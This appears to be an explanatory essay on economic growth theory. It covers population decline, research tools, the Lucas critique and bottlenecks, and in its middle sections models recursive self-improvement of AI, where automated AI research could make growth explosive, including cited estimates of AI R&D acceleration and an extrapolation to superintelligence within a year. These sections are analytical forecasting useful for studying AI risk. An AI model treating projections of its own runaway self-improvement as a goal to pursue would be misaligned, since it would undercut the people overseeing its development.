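In this theory, steady growth lasts only as long as the research effort keeps growing. The share of people in research can rise for a while, but once it reaches its limit, the research effort can grow only if the population does. Jones (2022) asks in *The End of Economic Growth?* what happens if the population falls. Women need to have slightly more than two children on average to keep a population constant. In the 2019 United Nations figures Jones cites, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

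Jones assumes that everyone has some chance of producing ideas and that the population shrinks at a constant rate. Income then approaches a ceiling while the number of people approaches zero, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet. This happens even in Romer's model. If the population falls by 1 percent a year and income growth starts at 1 percent, the growth rate also falls by 1 percent of itself each year. Total growth is therefore finite, and income levels off at 2.7 times its starting level.

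The ceiling is lower if ideas get harder to find. For a population that shrinks at rate η, and ideas that initially grow at rate g₀, the stock of ideas ends up at

(1 + β × g₀ / (λ × η))^(1/β)

times its initial size. With λ = 1, β = 3 and both rates at 1 percent, this is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. Income therefore rises by only about 60 percent, and half of that gain comes in the first 50 years. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2, which fit the evidence of Bloom and colleagues about as well, the total gain is about 90 percent.

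A constant population is much less of a problem than a shrinking one. With the same λ = 1 and β = 3, income rises by about 60 percent in the first century and reaches about three times its starting level after 1,000 years. Growth becomes very slow, but income keeps rising without limit.

Birth rates could recover. Jones also considers a society that chooses the birth rate that is best for everyone's long-run welfare. Its population and income can both grow indefinitely if it acts early enough, but if it waits too long, even the best policy from then on leads to the Empty Planet.

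Research can also increase without more births. Jones points out that many talented people in China and India have never had the chance to become researchers, and that barriers have kept many women from becoming inventors. Removing these obstacles could support growth for decades, but the number of talented people is also limited. If machines could replace people in research, however, the number of researchers would no longer depend on births.

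## What a discovery that speeds up research does to a growth law

The way people make discoveries has changed many times, for example with the arrival of microscopes, laboratories and computers. Machines that replace researchers would be an extreme case. How such a change affects growth depends on which part of the growth equation it alters.

A discovery may raise output without changing how research works. If a new kind of engine spreads over 20 years and leaves the economy 10 percent richer than it would otherwise have been, growth is about half a percentage point higher for those 20 years and then returns to its old rate. A discovery may also make researchers more productive, which raises δ in the idea production function, dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β), or s in the growth equation, g = s × y^B. Or it may change which inputs feed back into research. If a laboratory can buy machines that do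 a researcher's work, a richer economy can afford more research without more people, and the feedback exponent B rises.

Steady growth becomes hyperbolic only if the exponent in the growth law changes. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of the stock of ideas, A, is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls as ideas accumulate. If the research input grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), and growth is hyperbolic if λ > β. The demographic transition lowered the exponent, because extra output no longer added researchers.

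### A tenfold rise in research productivity

In the earlier example, λ is 1, the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year, β is 3 and ideas grow by 1 percent a year. If a discovery then makes every researcher ten times as productive overnight, the growth rate of ideas, which is δ × L^λ / A^β, jumps from 1 percent to 10 percent.

It cannot stay there, because ideas now get harder to find much faster than the number of researchers grows. The growth rate g itself changes at the rate λn − βg. Before the discovery this was 3 − 3 × 1 = 0, so growth was steady. Just afterwards it is 3 − 3 × 10 = −27, so g starts falling by 27 percent of its own value per year. The full solution is

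g(t) = 1% / (1 − 0.9 × e^(−0.03t)),

where t is the number of years since the discovery.

| Years after the discovery | Growth of ideas per year | Stock of ideas compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | the same |
| 1 | 7.9% | 1.08 times |
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.31 times |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.49 times |
| 30 | 1.6% | 1.85 times |
| 100 | 1.05% | 2.12 times |
| In the long run | 1% | 2.15 times |

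The last figure follows from Jones's solution for the stock of ideas in steady growth. Growth settles back at 1 percent only when A³ has risen tenfold, as δ did, which means that A has risen by a factor of about 2.15, the cube root of 10. On the old path, ideas would have taken 77 years to grow that much. The discovery therefore gives the economy a one-time gain of 77 years and leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged.

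The temporary part can be much larger if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly. With β at 0.5 and research growing by 1 percent a year, the stock of ideas grows by 2 percent a year. The same discovery raises that growth rate to 20 percent. The rate is still about 11 percent after 10 years and 6 percent after 30, and the stock of ideas ends up at 100 times its level on the old path. An economist could firmly believe that growth will return to a steady rate and still expect several decades of very fast growth first.

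In Romer's model, where β is zero, a tenfold rise in s would keep the growth of ideas at ten times its old rate forever. Under the hyperbolic equation, the time left before the blow-up date is 1/(B × g), so the same rise cuts it to a tenth. With B = 0.55 and initial growth of 3 percent, the blow-up moves from 61 years away to six, and growth jumps immediately to 30 percent. Even a discovery that doubles output once but leaves s unchanged brings the date forward, because a larger economy grows faster under this law. Growth rises from 3 to 4.4 percent, and the blow-up is 41 years away instead of 61.

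People who agree about what a new research tool can do may still disagree about its effect on growth if they assume different growth laws.

### Inventions of a method of inventing

The best-known description of such a tool comes from the economist Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern take up his phrase "the invention of a method of inventing" in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2019). American corn breeders had mostly tried to improve varieties through self-fertilisation. Double-cross hybridisation, which combines four inbred lines in two rounds of crossing, gave them a repeatable procedure for producing a new variety for each locality, and it was later used for other crops. The procedure made all later varieties easier to create, whereas a single new variety would have raised yields only where it grew well.

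Lenses had both kinds of effect. In spectacles they were a useful product, and in microscopes and telescopes they let scientists study things nobody had seen before. A method of inventing can also be a way of organising people, such as the university or, later, the industrial research laboratory. Firms such as Siemens and Bell Labs made research an organised function of the company, as Tritsaris (2025) recounts in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*. Bell Labs then invented the transistor in 1947, which led to the modern computer and so to another new way of doing research.

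Some of these tools are narrow. Cockburn and colleagues mention the OncoMouse, a genetically engineered laboratory mouse that changed biomedical research but does not help design aircraft. If a tool doubles productivity in a field that does 5 percent of all research, average research productivity rises by about 5 percent. With β = 3, the stock of ideas eventually rises by 1.6 percent, too little to detect in national statistics. Cockburn and colleagues thought deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, might be unusual in being both a new method of inventing and useful in a very wide range of fields, as digital computing had been.

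In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of generative AI. They say that inventions in the method of invention bring a sustained increase in productivity growth because they make research cheaper. In the semi-endogenous model, the boost to growth from a single such improvement fades. The two claims are compatible if "sustained" means a few decades, or if the tool itself keeps improving, which Baily and colleagues expect of generative AI.

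Their evidence that generative AI already speeds up research is fairly weak. Patents related to AI rose by about half from 2018, but they mostly reflect research on AI, and the rise was over by 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research during their conference calls. These mentions may show that companies use AI for research, but not that it helps them find more ideas.

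### Why American growth did not speed up

Many of the great inventions that left American growth at about 2 percent automated some of the work of producing ideas, for example through better scientific instruments. Jones makes this point in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). It's a natural reason to doubt that AI will be different, but its strength depends on why the earlier inventions didn't change the growth rate.

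Past discoveries that sped up research may have arrived too slowly to raise growth noticeably. In the model with β = 3, suppose research productivity rises tenfold over 50 years instead of overnight. The growth of ideas then never exceeds about 2.5 percent, although the final gain is the same. If research productivity only doubles over 50 years, growth rises from 1 percent to a peak of 1.4 percent, an increase much smaller than the ordinary swings in American productivity growth between decades. Fifty years is a realistic delay for some technologies. Baily and colleagues note that engineers had the transistor and the basic principles of computer design by the end of the 1940s, and that the surge in productivity from information technology came about half a century later.

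With λ = 1, ten times as many researchers have the same effect as researchers who are ten times as productive, so the past growth of research effort is a useful comparison. American research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s without speeding up growth, so a large but gradual increase in research input is consistent with a steady growth rate.

Another possibility is that growth would have slowed without these inventions. The model makes this easy to state. If research productivity δ keeps rising at a rate x, long-run growth becomes

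g = (λn + x) / β.

A steady supply of new research tools thus raises the growth rate for as long as it continues. If tools made researchers 3 percent more productive each year while their number also grew by 3 percent, and ideas grew by only 1 percent, then β must have been 6 rather than 3, and growth would have been half as fast without the tools. Aghion, Jones and Jones likewise treat AI as the latest form of automation, a process that has gone on for about 200 years, and ask how it fits with constant growth rates. On this view, AI would have to be better than its predecessors to raise growth. Baily and colleagues similarly argue that if the gains from machine learning and other information technology are fading, generative AI must match them just to keep productivity growing at its recent rate.

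The argument that growth would have slowed is plausible but hard to check, because the growth rate alone is not enough to separate x from β. The argument also assumes that new tools arrived at a fairly even pace. This is more plausible than it sounds, because each tool took decades to spread and the periods of adoption would have overlapped. Evidence from individual fields would help more than further study of the national trend. If new tools mattered this much, research productivity should have risen in fields that adopted them early, relative to fields that adopted them late.

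Both explanations treat the earlier inventions as increases in research productivity. A microscope still needed a biologist and a computer still needed a programmer, so the supply of people continued to limit research. The American record is good evidence about tools that help researchers but much weaker evidence about machines that could replace them, because there is no earlier case. A sceptic can fairly reply that every past tool replaced people in some research tasks, and that AI may also fall well short of replacing them in all tasks.

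### When the behaviour behind a law changes

Robert Lucas made a well-known argument about why economic regularities break down, long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), he criticised the large statistical models that governments used to choose policies. The equations in these models summarise people's decisions, such as how much to save or produce. Those decisions depend on people's expectations, which a new policy changes, so the policy also changes the equations.

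One of Lucas's examples is the relation between inflation and output. A seller who sees the price of one product rise can't tell whether demand for that product has gone up or all prices are rising. Suppose sellers therefore raise output by half a percent for each percentage point of unexpected inflation. If inflation has averaged 2 percent for years, they expect 2 percent. In a year with 4 percent inflation, output is 1 percent above its trend. An economist who plots many such years finds a stable relation in which more inflation goes with more output.

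A government might then decide to keep inflation at 4 percent for good. Output would rise at first, but it would return to its trend once sellers expected 4 percent and were no longer surprised. The relation was real, and it would have kept giving good forecasts if nobody had tried to use it to raise output. Lucas therefore held that a model's success at short-term forecasting was no evidence about what would happen under a different policy.

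Lucas was writing about government policy, and in a footnote he treats changes in technology as a separate reason why equations drift, so applying his critique to growth laws extends it. The hyperbolic law is quite close to his original argument because it depended on how many children parents chose to have as they grew richer. When parents in the richest countries began to choose differently, the curve stopped describing those countries within a few decades.

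The steady law also depends on how much research firms and governments choose to do. They kept adding researchers, and they chose how many by weighing the cost against the likely return. If AI makes research far cheaper, they will probably choose a very different amount, and 150 years of steady growth are little help in predicting how much. The steady trend did last through large changes in behaviour, including the spread of schooling and the rise of corporate research, so it can evidently withstand some changes, but people did the research throughout that period.

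The critique implies only that a curve's good fit to past data is no reason to expect it to continue when the conditions behind it change. It gives no reason to expect faster growth rather than slower growth. Lucas's remedy was to model how people's decisions respond to the new conditions, which he thought was harder but entirely feasible.

### How firms might respond to automated research

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models one such decision, a firm's choice of how ambitious its research should be. In the model, new ideas come from combining old ones, sometimes from distant fields. For instance, astronomers used image-sharpening algorithms to correct blurred pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope, and doctors later adopted those algorithms. Distant combinations fail more often than close ones but are worth more when they succeed. A successful firm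 has a monopoly on its product until a rival makes a better one.

AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, which encourages firms to take on more ambitious research. But it also helps their rivals, and a bold discovery opens up opportunities for everyone who follows. As AI takes over more research tasks, firms can expect their monopolies to end sooner, and beyond some point they switch to safer projects that pay off quickly.

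Research can speed up even as projects become less ambitious. In the main simulation, ambition peaks when AI does about 80 percent of research tasks, but knowledge growth keeps speeding up as automation continues because more firms do research and discoveries come more often. Growth rises and later slows only in an alternative simulation, in which distant combinations bring larger gains and open more opportunities for rivals, and extra research firms get in one another's way less. In that simulation, ambition peaks when AI does about 25 percent of the tasks, and knowledge growth peaks at about 70 percent.

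In the March 2026 version of the paper, firms with fully automated research attempted no distant combinations at all. This result followed almost directly from an assumption that AI's power in research falls to zero when no human researchers are left. The revised version drops that assumption and reaches a milder conclusion. Its mechanism is more convincing because competition alone causes firms to retreat from ambitious projects.

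In either version, each degree of automation has its own constant growth rate, so automation can raise or lower growth in this model but doesn't make it hyperbolic. The main reason is the assumption that the price of AI rises in step with the stock of knowledge, as wages do, so AI never gets cheaper compared with people. In fact, by Baily and colleagues' figures, the price of a given amount of computing on a graphics chip fell by a factor of nearly 60 between 2007 and 2024. When Bazzichi and colleagues let the price of AI fall in the March version, knowledge grew more slowly than on the steady path, because so many firms entered that monopolies became too short to reward ambitious research. But the share of tasks that AI could do stayed fixed in that exercise, so people were still needed for the rest.

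## When automated research would make growth explosive

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so Good thought the machine could design better ones and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that this may not happen if ideas get harder to find. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them, each improvement takes longer than the last, even though machines do all the research.

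The case for explosive growth therefore needs three premises. AI has to be able to do researchers' work, the amount of AI labour has to grow as technology improves or as people invest, and the extra labour has to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Good's argument omits the third premise, which is a condition on λ and β.

### AI that makes AI more efficient

The simplest case involves only software. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of AI work that one unit of computing power can do, and let C be the computing power available for research. If AI does all the research, the research labour is

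L = C × A,

because more efficient software runs more artificial researchers on the same chips. Ord puts this into the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

If C is fixed, this is the growth equation from earlier with a feedback exponent B of λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic only if λ is greater than β. When efficiency doubles, the number of artificial researchers doubles too, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ. But the next percentage gain is 2^β times as hard to find.

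Suppose λ is 0.8, so doubling the researchers speeds up research 1.74 times. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes further gains 1.41 times as hard, and the growth rate rises by 23 percent. If β is 1, further gains become twice as hard, and the growth rate falls by 13 percent. In the table, efficiency starts by tripling every year, which is a continuous growth rate of 110 percent a year because e^1.1 is about 3.

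| Years | Growth rate if β = 0.5 | Efficiency if β = 0.5 | Growth rate if β = 1 | Efficiency if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110% | 1 | 110% | 1 |
| 1 | 164% | 3.8 | 90% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 324% | 36 | 76% | 6.2 |
| 3 | 11,000% | 4.6 million | 66% | 13 |
| 10 | past the blow-up date | – | 34% | 336 |

With β = 0.5, the blow-up comes after 1/(0.3 × 1.1), or about 3 years. With β = 1, efficiency rises 336-fold in ten years, far less than the 59,000-fold gain from tripling every year. The two cases are hard to tell apart in the first year, when efficiency rises 3.8-fold with β = 0.5 and 2.7-fold with β = 1.

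Both cases start with AI doing exactly as much research as people do now. If automation instead multiplies research labour by ten overnight, efficiency immediately grows 6.3 times as fast. With β = 0.5, the blow-up comes in under six months. With β = 1, growth starts slowing at once, but it takes almost four years to return to its old rate. By then efficiency has risen 10,000-fold, which would have taken more than eight years at the old rate. So if λ is below β, progress can still be very fast for a while, even though there is no blow-up.

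Ord notes that this model describes an explosion of AI labour rather than intelligence, because the artificial researchers become more numerous but no more capable. He calls it something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. But the generation time of real research would prevent a literal blow-up. Efficiency must also have some upper limit, though nobody knows how far away it is.

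### Estimates for AI software

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio follows from two growth rates. When research effort grows steadily at a rate n, ideas eventually grow at λn/β, as in the semi-endogenous model. Dividing the growth rate of ideas by the growth rate of effort therefore gives λ/β, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the return to research. The software loop accelerates if this return is above 1. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a return of about 1/3 for the American economy and 5 for computer chips.

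Researchers measure the efficiency of AI software by comparing how much computing power successive methods need to reach the same performance. The training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on model size and on whether the estimate covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

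Research effort is harder to measure because it combines people with computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* weights the growth of each input by its share of spending. The staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. One study attributes about a third of the cost of developing models to researchers' pay. If the rest is computing power, research effort has roughly tripled every year. That growth rate gives a rough value of λ/β for each estimate of efficiency growth.

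| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, another estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All software progress, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All software progress, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The two cases worked out above have ratios of 1.6 and 0.8, both well within this range, so the data can't yet show whether fully automated software research would accelerate or slow down. Staff numbers also include many people who do no research, and the method assumes that effort and efficiency have grown steadily for a long time, which is doubtful in such a young field.

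Even a precise ratio would not give a blow-up date. A ratio of 1.6 is consistent with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, but also with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.25. In the second case B is 0.15 instead of 0.3, and the blow-up takes six years instead of three.

The gap between small and large models matters because the loop holds computing power fixed. Some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. While companies keep enlarging their training runs, the growing benefit of such methods looks like software progress. That benefit would stop growing if computing power were fixed, so past progress overstates λ/β for the loop.

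Davidson thinks the overstatement is small, because AI companies probably measure progress every few months. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, it grows by about a third in three months, and the benefit of a method changes little in that time. Davidson is guessing how often companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data needed to check.

The estimates could also be too low because outsiders have to guess how much computing power companies used to train recent models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that better algorithms account for much of the recent gain in AI capabilities, and that more efficient training can improve a model with the same computing power or less, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

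If a model needed less computing power than outsiders assumed, its software was more efficient than they calculated. For example, suppose their estimates of computing power were right for 2024 but three times too high for 2026. Efficiency that seemed to triple every year would have grown 5.2-fold a year, and λ/β would be 1.5 instead of 1. But companies made the recent algorithmic progress while their computing power was growing fast, so this progress is weak evidence about what would happen if computing power stopped growing.

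The discussion so far applies to fully automated research. While people still do part of the work, doubling the efficiency of AI less than doubles total research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore multiplies the return to research by two more factors: how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when its software is more efficient. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without growth in staff or computing power. Under full automation with L = C × A, the two extra factors multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to λ/β > 1.

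The paper calibrates the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises a model's results on many tests. It finds that for the loop to sustain itself, each additional point must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. These reports are weak evidence, because people can easily misjudge how much time a tool saves them. The paper also finds that the gain per point has been rising, so it does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

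### When output can buy workers

Software could become far more efficient without explosive growth of gross world product (GWP). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI might become very good at speeding up training code, because a computer can check the result immediately, but improve much less at tasks with little good training data. Software progress would then accelerate without accelerating growth in the rest of the economy.

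Growth becomes explosive if output can be reinvested in machines that replace workers throughout the economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out conditions for explosive growth in 2017. They distinguish growth that keeps accelerating but stays finite on every date from growth that makes output infinite by a particular date. Which happens depends on what machines can do in production as well as in research.

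Let K be the stock of capital, including computers and robots, and let output be A × K^α times a constant for inputs that nobody can increase. If technology A grows at a rate g and people invest a fixed share of output, capital eventually grows at g/(1−α). This is faster than g because the extra output pays for more machines, which produce more output again. If machines also do the research, and output pays for them, ideas tend to grow λ/β times as fast as capital. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the two effects:

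(λ/β) / (1−α).

As in the earlier example of ideas and capital, there is a blow-up date if the product is above 1.

If machines do all the research but people are still needed to produce goods, α is about one-third, and λ/β has to be above 2/3 for a blow-up. If machines replace workers in production too, the main fixed input is land and other natural resources. If their share is 5 percent, α is 0.95, and λ/β only has to be above 0.05. For the American economy, λ/β is estimated at 1/3, so automating research alone would not cause a blow-up, but automating both research and production would, even though ideas very quickly get harder to find.

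In their literature review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not. If machines can do everything workers do, people can increase every input to production except natural resources by investing more.

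Suppose there is no resource limit and a machine produces half its value in a year. If people invest 20 percent of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, the stock of machines grows by 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 5 percent a year. Even with no further inventions, it can keep growing at that rate forever. If better technology raises the output of each machine by 2 percent a year, the stock's growth rate reaches 15 percent after 35 years and 35 percent after 70. Growth is then faster than exponential, but output never becomes infinite in a finite time.

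So full automation of production doesn't guarantee explosive growth soon. Trammell and Korinek make an exception for economies that save almost nothing or whose machines take a very long time to reproduce themselves. In the example, a machine that produces twice its own value each year would bring 35 percent growth immediately. The timing therefore depends as much on how quickly robots and data centres could build more of themselves as on when AI can do the last human job.

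Even if natural resources keep growth from accelerating, automation could still make it much faster. Trammell and Korinek find that growth is exponential if resources have a fixed 5 percent share of output and technology improves at a steady rate. Automation raises the share of capital from 33 to 95 percent. With the same technical progress, growth of 2 percent a year would then become about 27 percent, just short of the threshold for explosive growth. This assumes that machines can partly make up for a shortage of resources. If they can't, the fixed resource eventually stops growth.

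Trammell and Korinek also argue that full automation does not require a sudden breakthrough. If machines can do all human work at some price, and wages keep rising, the machines eventually become cheaper than people. For example, a machine that costs $1 million a year to run might do the work of someone who earns $50,000. If wages rise by 2 percent a year, the machine becomes cheaper than the worker after about 150 years. If the machine's cost also falls by 10 percent a year, this happens after about 24 years. On this argument, faster growth would come eventually, but the date depends heavily on the cost of the machines.

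Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Labour stopped being accumulable with the demographic transition, but AI that can do people's work would in effect make labour accumulable again, because a richer economy could buy more AI.

Davidson found that many models designed to explain modern, steady growth predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour. Without that change, the semi-endogenous models among them predict that growth will slow as population growth slows. The standard explanation of the past 150 years is therefore compatible with either stagnation or explosive growth, depending on how well AI can substitute for labour. But the models assume that capital can replace labour, so their agreement is not evidence that AI will make this possible.

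### A network of research fields

Research in one field often helps another. Better chips run more AI researchers, and more efficient software lets each chip do more. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the economy as a network of such fields. They call any growth faster than exponential "explosive", a weaker requirement than growth of 30 percent a year.

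An example with two fields shows why the network matters. Suppose AI does all the research on software and chips, and the amount of AI labour is software efficiency times chip performance. In each field, let λ be 0.6 and β be 1, so the return is 0.6. If only one field improves, its growth slows down, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 percent, AI labour rises by about 2 percent, and the yearly improvement in each field rises by about 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 percent. The yearly improvements grow faster than the technologies themselves, so the growth rate rises. Growth is hyperbolic because the two returns add up to 1.2, which is above 1.

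The general condition uses a matrix, a table of numbers with a row and a column for each accumulating input. Each number is the percentage by which the yearly addition to the row's input rises when the column's input rises by 1 percent. In the example, all four numbers are 0.6. Davidson and colleagues show that growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a combination of inputs whose proportions it leaves unchanged. In the example, that combination is an equal percentage rise in software and chips, and the eigenvalue is 1.2, so growth accelerates. With a single input, the matrix is the number 1 + λ − β, so the condition is again λ > β.

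The same matrix can include economic feedback. If AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more chips and experiments, this economic loop adds to the technological one. Growth can then accelerate even if neither loop is strong enough alone. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that the economic loops will be slower, because companies have to sell the products and build the data centres before they can use the extra computing power.

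Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. If AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a blow-up date within six years. This suggests that robots would not have to take over most of the economy first. A field with high returns can strengthen the loop a lot even when AI does little of its research. In the two-field example, suppose the return to chip research is 5, as the figures for Moore's law imply, and AI does 5 percent of that research. Chips then add about 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 to the strength of the loop, so software needs a return of only 0.75 instead of 1.

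The simulation starts from fully automated software research, so it does not predict that growth will explode within six years. Its basis in recent trends is also uncertain, because estimates of yearly efficiency gains differ widely. If the return to software research were 0.4, the low end of the range, the loop in the two-field example would have a strength of only 0.65, and growth would slow down. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but this leaves open whether it would.

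### Can AI do the research yet?

AI already does much of the work around research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of ideas, because AI makes long programs easy to write whether or not they lead to useful results. Anthropic also says it does not yet have an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people.

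AI does best at research when it has a numerical score to improve. The AI company Prime Intellect had models compete at the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. The starting method took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in under nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap to the human record. The second-best model closed 54 percent. None of the models produced a fundamentally new method, and everything that helped resembled techniques already in the literature.

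AI has done worse on tests that require a new method. One benchmark has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, an AI agent has to improve one part of a system and show that the improvement also works in other settings and scales. The agents were far from reliably beating human-designed methods, and they were better at tuning existing methods than at inventing new ones.

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, describes it as early evidence from two case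 studies. However, the method avoids a weakness of most benchmarks, which test only tasks with easily checked answers.

These results are a reason to doubt that AI can fully replace researchers today, but they are weak evidence about whether it could next year, because AI models are improving quickly. The growth models also don't require AI to work the way people do. AI that is poor at choosing research questions could still add to the research effort by running many more experiments, as long as people choose well among the results.

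The speed of progress inside an AI company is a more direct measure of how much AI adds. The best available evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models now improve at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attribute 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

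The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent figure. Companies use compute to test research ideas as well as to train models. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If research labour and research compute both double, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46 percent. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for them, and Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration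 to less than half.

The dispute also affects the condition for a blow-up. In the software loop, C is fixed, so extra AI labour has to share the same computing power for experiments. If this lowered λ from 0.8 to 0.55, with β still at 0.5, B would fall from 0.3 to 0.05, and the blow-up would take 18 years instead of 3. More efficient software might reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which would offset part of this effect.

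Anthropic's safety policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

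Whether the speedup compounds depends on λ and β, and can't be inferred from a doubled pace alone. With λ = 0.8, AI that multiplies research labour by 2.4 doubles the growth rate of efficiency whatever the value of β. If AI then took over all the research and computing power stayed fixed, the growth rate would keep rising with β = 0.5 and start falling with β = 1. At a real company, staff and computing power are growing too, which can hide a slowdown. To tell whether the speedup is compounding, outsiders would need to know how fast each input to research is growing, but no AI company has published how much computing power it uses to run AI researchers.

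## Bottlenecks that could hold growth down

A company can double the pace of its AI research without doing much for the wider economy, because growth also depends on tasks that AI does badly or not at all. Economists call a task a weak link if doing more of other tasks can't make up for it, so that it limits total output. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring leaked in cold weather, a failure that better engines would not have prevented. Similarly, Charles Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive.

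Some weak links would only delay an acceleration until someone finds a way to automate them. Others might never go away and would cap output or its growth rate.

### What free software would add to output

The effect of weak links depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 and the price of a task halves, people buy twice as much of it, and its share of total spending stays the same. If σ is below 1, they buy less than twice as much, and its share falls. If σ is 0, production needs all tasks in fixed proportions.

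The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5. Let X be the amount of the tasks that AI will make free and Z the amount of all other tasks. Output Y is then given by

1/Y = a/X + b/Z,

where a and b are constants. In competitive markets, each group's share of income equals its share of this sum. If software earns 2 percent of income, a/X is 2 percent of 1/Y. With unlimited free software, a/X vanishes, 1/Y falls by 2 percent and output rises by about 2 percent. If the free tasks earn half of all income, 1/Y halves and output doubles. Travel works the same way, since removing half of a journey's time can only double the average speed.

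For any σ below 1, unlimited supply of tasks with income share s multiplies output by

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)),

as Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, show.

| Income share of the free tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| One-third (half of all labour income) | +11% | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
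| 50% | +19% | +35% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The estimates are very sensitive to σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs. Conversable Economist reports Jones's calculation that automating half of the economy's inputs would raise GDP by 19 percent, which is the result for σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.5, the same automation would double GDP.

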